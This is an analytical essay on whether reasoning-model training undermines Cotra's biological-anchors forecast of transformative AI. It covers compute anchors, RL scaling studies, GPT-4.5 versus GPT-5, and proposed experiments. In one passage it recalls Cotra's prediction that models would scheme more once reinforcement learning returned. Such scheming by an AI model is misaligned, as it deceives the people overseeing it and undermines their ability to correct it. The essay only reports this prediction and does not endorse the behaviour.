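David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, go further in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that AI trained on human data will approach the limits of what people already know, and that future systems will learn mostly from their own experience. Such a system would keep learning for months or years and act in the real world as well as in conversation. Its rewards would come from measurable results, such as a student's exam score, and it might reason in ways that don't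 resemble human language. Their example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 human-written formal proofs and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

Reasoning models only partly match what Silver and Sutton describe. They learn from their own attempts, and a verifier rewards the result. But each attempt is short and separate, the model normally stops learning after release, and it reasons in language it learned from people. AlphaZero, which Cotra cited, also learned from experience before 2020. The essay is therefore a better argument about future systems than about the gains since 2024.

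The argument is serious for those future systems. Cotra estimates when a project could afford one training run, but a system that keeps learning while in use has no final training run. A forecaster could instead add up all the compute the system uses over its lifetime. But if the system spends most of that time waiting for results, compute is no longer the limiting input, and the forecast fails.

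Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, holds a more practical version of the critics' view. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, he and Cotra discussed an agent that could reliably do the shopping or plan a wedding. He would find it very convincing if a small team could build one now, even if it were too slow and expensive to sell. But he had seen nothing to suggest that more compute would make agents reliable without new innovations. A defender can agree with all of this, because Cotra's model assumes new innovations every year. Narayanan's point counts against the framework only if the innovations come much less regularly than the trend implies.

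### Cotra's later views

Cotra no longer endorses the dates in her report. By 2022, two years before o1, she had moved her median to about 2040, and she attributed most of that change to further thought and discussion rather than to events. One of her reasons was that meta-learning might be unnecessary, which made short-horizon training more plausible to her.

She had also expected reinforcement learning to become important again. In an October 2025 interview, the 80,000 Hours host Rob Wiblin recalled her earlier prediction that models would scheme more once developers put reinforcement learning "back into the mix". So even before reasoning models, she did not expect developers to reach transformative AI just by enlarging GPT-3.

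Her recent statements point to much faster progress than her report did. Wiblin quotes her as seeing a "pretty good chance" that by 2050 the world will differ from today's as much as today's differs from the hunter-gatherer era. In 2020, her median date for transformative AI to first arrive was 2050. In March 2026, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she wrote that the forecasts for software engineering she had made on 14 January already felt much too conservative.

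She still used the framework in her 2026 estimate of how fast methods are improving, dividing progress into training compute and better methods as she had in her report. On that evidence she is closer to the defenders, though with very different inputs. But her repeated underestimates support the critics' complaint that a well-organised model gives little protection against bad inputs.

### A shorter horizon with the same framework

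A third position is that reasoning training changed something important, but that the change belongs in the 2020 training requirement. On this view, because reasoning models needed so little long-horizon training, a forecaster should move weight towards the short-horizon anchor and leave the algorithmic-progress term alone. Cotra's 2022 revision was a step in this direction. Kokotajlo also thought her distribution for the requirement should be substantially lower, though horizons were not his only reason.

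The choice between the two terms greatly affects the forecast date. A one-time 10x gain makes that date only about a year earlier at the faster growth rate, while moving from the medium horizon to the short one lowers the requirement about 3,000-fold. The table applies the simplified calculation from GPT-3's training run to the three neural-network anchors.

| Anchor | Median requirement | Date at 3.6x a year | Date at 10.7x a year |
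|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 10³¹ FLOP | 2034 | 2027 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 2040 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 10³⁸ FLOP | 2046 | 2034 |

Shortening the horizon from medium to short brings the date forward by six years at the slower growth rate and by three to four years at the faster one. With the medium-horizon anchor, correcting the growth rate brings the date forward by nine years. Alexander is therefore right that the rate mattered most, but he dismisses the horizon too quickly.

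Defenders can object that a 3,000-fold reduction is far more than anyone has measured. Epoch AI's range for the gain from reasoning ends at about 100x. Someone who holds the third position can answer that the two figures describe different things. Epoch AI measured how much better existing models became at existing tests, while the horizon describes how much training a transformative model would need on tasks that nobody has yet trained a model to do. That answer is reasonable, but it means that the larger figure relies on extrapolating from maths and programming to much longer work that is harder to check. Shifting some weight away from the longer horizons is therefore easier to justify than dropping them.

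Critics can object that this is one more convenient adjustment. In a later exchange, Kokotajlo recalled changing each input in Cotra's spreadsheet to what he thought was right and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky replied that if the same model can give 2030 or 2050, the forecaster is probably choosing inputs to fit an intuition. Kokotajlo thought working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he found it hard to be sure and agreed that people often fit models to what they already believe.

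Yudkowsky is right that the framework alone does not determine a date. The third position is less open to his complaint than a general appeal to algorithmic progress, because Cotra's report specified the horizons and the compute each would require years before reasoning models existed, and she had told Filan what kind of result would make her favour shorter ones. It also gives an early date that could soon be proved wrong. If effective compute passes 10³¹ FLOP around 2027 and no transformative model follows within a few years, a forecaster who put most weight on the short-horizon anchor would have to shift that weight back to longer horizons.

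## Observations that would tell the two readings apart

It would take several years to find out whether 10³¹ FLOP is enough for a transformative model. Other observations could distinguish the two positions sooner, provided each side commits to a prediction before anyone knows the result. The table lists the predictions that follow from each side's argument.

| Observation | Defenders should predict | Critics should predict | Evidence so far |
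|---|---|---|---|
| The same reasoning training on base models of several sizes | A gain worth a similar multiple of training compute at each size | No gain below some size, or a multiple that keeps growing | Larger models learn faster, but the advantage seems to flatten above 32 billion parameters |
| A large pretrained model against a smaller reasoning model | With enough extra pretraining, the large model catches up | The large model stays behind on reasoning tasks | GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 on many tasks with less training compute |
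| The size of later training runs | Developers return to larger runs once reinforcement learning stops being cheap | Capability keeps rising without larger runs | Training compute grew little during 2025 |
| Modern reasoning training on a 2020 model | It works once the model has enough compute | It works at 2020's scale, or fails at any scale without newer data | Only indirect evidence, which points to data |
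| A forecast with parameters frozen in 2024 | Knowing a model's compute improves the prediction of its score | A straight line through past scores does at least as well | A rough calculation favours the line |
| Tasks that are hard to check | Gains spread about as widely as those from pretraining | Gains stay close to what developers can check | Limited transfer |
| A record benchmark score | Yes | Yes | Fits both positions |

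### Reasoning gains at different base-model sizes

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, gave the same reinforcement learning to seven Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They trained on more than 50,000 maths problems and measured the error rate L on 500 others. For each model they found

log L = −k·log C + E

where C is reinforcement-learning compute and E depends on the model. A tenfold increase in C divides the error rate by 10^k, so a model with a larger k learns faster. They related k to the number of parameters N by

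k = K_max ÷ (1 + N₀/N)

A model with N₀ parameters has half the maximum learning speed, and one with nine times as many has 90% of it. Tan and colleagues closely predicted the learning speed of the 72-billion-parameter model using only the models with up to 32 billion parameters. The formula also fitted four Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. However, the formula always levels off, so a good fit is weak evidence that learning speed levels off. In the Qwen series, the evidence for flattening above 32 billion parameters comes from a single larger model.

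The learning speed k is not a compute-equivalent gain, but a hypothetical example shows how the two are related. Suppose each tenfold increase in pretraining compute cuts the error rate by 20%, and reasoning training cuts it by 36% at every model size. Two tenfold increases in pretraining compute would also cut it by 36%, so reasoning training is equivalent to 100 times more pretraining compute at every size. If reasoning training cuts the error rate by more in larger models, that multiple grows with size. On these assumptions, the pattern in the Qwen models implies a multiple that grows among small models and levels off among large ones. That would favour the defenders, whose forecasts are about large models.

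In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on the same 50 billion tokens, then trained each with reinforcement learning until it stopped improving. On the MATH competition problems, the larger model started and finished higher but gained no more from reinforcement learning. Adding 10 billion tokens of text rich in maths and reasoning to the smaller model's pretraining made its gain much larger. The extra text raised pretraining compute by a fifth, whereas the larger model took four times as much, so pretraining compute alone was a poor guide to the gain from reinforcement learning.

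This does not contradict the Qwen results, because a larger model can learn faster without gaining more in total. Bansal and colleagues also measured gains in test scores, which are hard to compare between models with different starting scores. If a tenfold increase in compute raises the log-odds of success by 1, it lifts one model from 5% to 12.5% and another from 50% to 73%.

In chess experiments covering 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, Shen and colleagues also found that how quickly a model improved depended more on the amount of pretraining text than on the number of parameters. They caution that this holds only in the range they studied, before scores level off.

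The closest thing to a threshold in these experiments appeared early in pretraining. When Bansal and colleagues started reinforcement learning from checkpoints (saved versions of the unfinished model) that had seen 4 to 10 billion tokens, some runs on school arithmetic succeeded and others failed, depending on the random seed. Reinforcement learning was also less effective on the harder MATH problems. A threshold may therefore reflect problem difficulty, since a model learns only from problems it sometimes solves. A critic who finds that small models gain nothing from olympiad problems should check whether they gain from easier ones.

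### An experiment that would settle the question of size

A decisive experiment would use base models that differ only in scale, across a range wide enough to show a trend. The models below would be trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, close to Chinchilla scaling, and each would use 16 times as much compute as the one before.

| Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Pretraining FLOP |
|---|---|---|
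| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| 4 billion | 80 billion | 1.9 × 10²¹ |
| 16 billion | 320 billion | 3.1 × 10²² |
| 64 billion | 1.3 trillion | 4.9 × 10²³ |
| 256 billion | 5.1 trillion | 7.9 × 10²⁴ |

All the models would have the same design and be trained on the same mix of text. Researchers would then give them the same reinforcement learning, with problems at several levels of difficulty, the same limit on solution length and several random seeds. They would also train a second copy of each model to answer the same problems directly, so that the reasoning models would not have the advantage of extra practice at maths. At the two smallest sizes, they would train additional models on four times as much text to separate the effect of more data from the effect of size.

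Researchers would measure how much pretraining compute a direct-answer model needs to match each reasoning model. They could find this by interpolating between the models they had trained, without extrapolating to sizes nobody has built. The largest model would serve mainly as a reference, and researchers could measure gains of up to 16x for the 64-billion-parameter model.

Pretraining the five main models would take about 2.5 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3. Josephson puts DeepSeek-V3's final run at 2.79 million GPU-hours, so at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, pretraining all five would cost about $14 million. Reinforcement learning and the extra models would add to the cost, but a large AI company could easily afford the total.

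Gains of about 10x at each of the four smaller sizes would support the defenders. If the three smallest models gained nothing at any level of difficulty and the fourth gained more than 16x, the critics would have a strong case.

A steady increase would be harder to interpret. Suppose the gain doubled with each 16-fold increase in compute and was 10x for the 64-billion-parameter model. If that pattern continued to 10³⁴ FLOP, the gain would reach nearly 4,000x. With effective compute growing 10.7x a year, this would bring the forecast date forward by three and a half years instead of one. Defenders could put such a gain into their formula, but most of it would come from extrapolating across ten orders of magnitude of compute.

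### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

Two OpenAI models from 2025 roughly represent the two ways of improving AI. GPT-4.5 relied on a very large pretraining run, while GPT-5 relied much more on reasoning training and probably used less compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives a simplified example in which a company spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. With the new techniques, the company can get the same performance by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training, which cuts the total cost about ninefold.

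Defenders can describe this saving as a multiplier on compute, and critics can answer that OpenAI got a better model without more scale. Deciding between them requires knowing whether further pretraining could have caught up. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow fitted a trend to eight Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and used it to predict GPT-4.5's gain from about ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute. GPT-4.5 did at least as well as the trend predicted. This counts against critics who think pretraining had stopped working, although a trend from Meta's models may have the wrong slope for OpenAI's.

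GPT-4.5's weakness at coding is not clear evidence for reasoning training either. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI considered it worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet (an informal name for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet), a smaller, non-reasoning model. Better data or other kinds of post-training could explain the difference.

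The comparison also lacks a model of GPT-4.5's size with GPT-5's post-training. Without one, nobody can tell whether the gains from pretraining and reasoning training multiply, as they should if reasoning training is a constant multiplier. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI chose a smaller model because it was short of time, compute for experiments and suitable training data, and faced strong competition. If so, the choice shows which method produced faster gains in 2025, but not how large the gains from either could become.

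Both models' compute figures cover only the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more total compute than developing GPT-4.5. If OpenAI used a larger model to write some of GPT-5's training data, part of that model's compute arguably counts toward GPT-5's total too.

Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5. It cites one estimate that post-training compute is growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training would go from 1% of pretraining compute to 100% in eight months, and further growth would require much larger training runs.

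A reliable estimate of the training compute for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, would test this prediction. A run larger than GPT-4.5's would fit the defenders' view that developers had only temporarily found something cheaper to scale, though if most of the compute went to reinforcement learning, it would not show that pretraining had become the main route again. A smaller run would mean that better methods and data had produced a record-setting model with less training compute than a model released a year and a half earlier.

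### Reasoning training on a 2020 model

An experiment with a GPT-3-like model could show what 2020 methods lacked. Researchers would rebuild the model with its original design and text from 2020, then apply modern reasoning training. They would also pretrain three more base models with the same compute, one with a current design, one with current text and one with both. Finally, they would train the all-2020 version with ten times more compute, about as much as DeepSeek-V3's pretraining used.

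| Where reasoning training first brings a large gain | What was missing in 2020 |
|---|---|
| The 2020 model at GPT-3's compute | The training method |
| The 2020 model with ten times more compute | Scale |
| The 2020 design with current text | Data |
| The current design with 2020 text | Architecture |

If scale was missing in 2020, the defenders are right that reasoning gains depended on the compute growth they were already forecasting. If the training method was missing, a better one could have produced a large gain then without more scale, which helps the critics. But Cotra's definition of 2020 methods allowed researchers a few years to develop such ideas, so this result would count more against the smooth algorithmic-progress term than against her training requirement. If data was missing, forecasters would need to estimate the supply of data separately.

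GPT-3 could handle only 2,048 tokens at a time, while DeepSeek eventually allowed R1-Zero 65,536. Researchers would need to give every model the same longer limit or choose problems with short solutions. Otherwise, they might mistake the effect of a short token limit for an inability to reason.

Some existing results are relevant to parts of this experiment. Gundlach and colleagues found nearly parallel curves for older and newer transformers, which suggests that outdated components were not a major obstacle to scaling. However, those models were small and learned only to predict text.

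Bansal and colleagues provide stronger evidence about data. After 4 billion tokens, their 1-billion-parameter model had used about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of GPT-3's training compute. Reinforcement learning still raised its accuracy on school arithmetic from about 2% to 18%. GPT-3 had more than enough compute for problems this easy. The small model's advantage may have been its text, about a fifth of which was high-quality mathematics. Part of the improvement may also have come from learning the answer format, which the training rewarded.

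Epoch AI reports that gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. Epoch AI calculates that this implies algorithmic progress of 2x to 5x a year, or between 32x and about 3,100x over five years. Something other than training compute was therefore missing in 2020, but the comparison combines the effects of changes in design, data and reasoning training, which the experiment with four base models would separate.

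### Scoring a frozen forecast

Astral Codex Ten credits the defenders because correcting Cotra's and Davidson's inputs produces a plausible date of around 2030. But those corrections use data from 2020 to 2025, so they do not test whether the framework could have predicted those years. A fair test would freeze every input at an earlier date and compare the resulting forecast with a simple extrapolation.

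Cotra's forecast of growth in effective compute allows a rough version of this test. At the 3.6x a year she expected, effective compute would have grown about 600-fold in five years, while Epoch AI's 10.7x implies about 140,000-fold. Her forecast was too low by a factor of about 230. If she had continued the 1.7x trend from image classifiers instead of adjusting it downwards, she would have been too low by a factor of about 60. The simple extrapolation was better, but this counts against her adjustment and not necessarily against the framework.

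A forecaster could test the framework itself by fixing its inputs as of August 2024, just before o1. These would include the rate of algorithmic progress, the increase in score from each tenfold rise in effective compute, and the benchmarks and their difficulty. The forecaster would then predict each later model's score from its actual training compute, so that mistakes about company budgets don't affect the test, and compare the predictions with a straight line extended from the best earlier scores. If the framework were no more accurate than the line, knowing the compute would not have improved the forecast.

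The Epoch Capabilities Index gives a rough idea of the result. Before the 2024 acceleration, the best score rose by about 8.3 points a year. If effective compute was growing 10.7x a year then, each tenfold increase corresponded to a gain of about eight points. The best score just before o1 was 132. The table shows what each method would have predicted for September 2026.

| Forecast frozen before o1 | Predicted best score |
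|---|---|
| Straight line at the old rate | 149 |
| Framework, with physical compute growing 3.6x a year | 149 |
| Framework, with physical compute growing 1.6x a year | 143 |
| Framework at 1.6x, plus one 10x reasoning gain | 151 |
| Actual best score | 166 |

Training compute grew 1.6x a year between GPT-4 and GPT-5. If it kept growing at about that pace for later models, the framework did worse than the line, because it predicted slower progress when compute grew more slowly. Adding the reasoning gain, which Epoch AI did not estimate until August 2025, improves the prediction but still leaves it 15 points too low.

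This calculation favours the critics, but it is rough. The old rate comes from an analysis that used later data to choose when the acceleration began, and the compute of many leading models is uncertain. The straight line was also off by 17 points. To do better than the framework, critics need to predict the faster pace in advance, for example from the supply of training environments or from reinforcement-learning compute.

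The forecast also needs narrow inputs. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* describes an earlier report in which different reasonable assumptions gave answers more than three orders of magnitude apart. With effective compute growing 10.7x a year, a range that wide covers nearly three years of progress, so a forecaster could wait for the result and then choose the value that fit it best.

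### Observations that fit both positions

A high benchmark score alone does not tell the two readings apart, because developers can raise it with more pretraining, better data, reasoning training or longer thinking. GPT-6 Astra's record score on the Epoch Capabilities Index could have come from any of these. The ranking also varies by subject, and Epoch AI puts Astra three points behind Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering. A score is much more informative when the developer also publishes the model's training compute, its thinking budget and the score of its base model.

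The falling compute needed for training also fits both positions. According to Josephson, the final run for Llama 3.1-405B took 30.8 million GPU-hours, 11 times as many as DeepSeek-V3's, and on more powerful chips. He credits much of DeepSeek's efficiency to improvements in the network and to more efficient arithmetic. A tenfold saving can therefore come from changes that nobody calls a paradigm break. Defenders can likewise treat a higher measured rate of algorithmic progress, such as the median of 16x a year in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, as a new value for that term in their forecasts, while critics can treat it as evidence that the old trend no longer applies.

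Even transformative AI arriving around 2030 would not settle the dispute, because the corrected forecasts predict it and Yudkowsky also expected AI well before Cotra's date. It would be better evidence if defenders of those forecasts had also stated in advance how much effective compute the successful model would take and how they would measure it.
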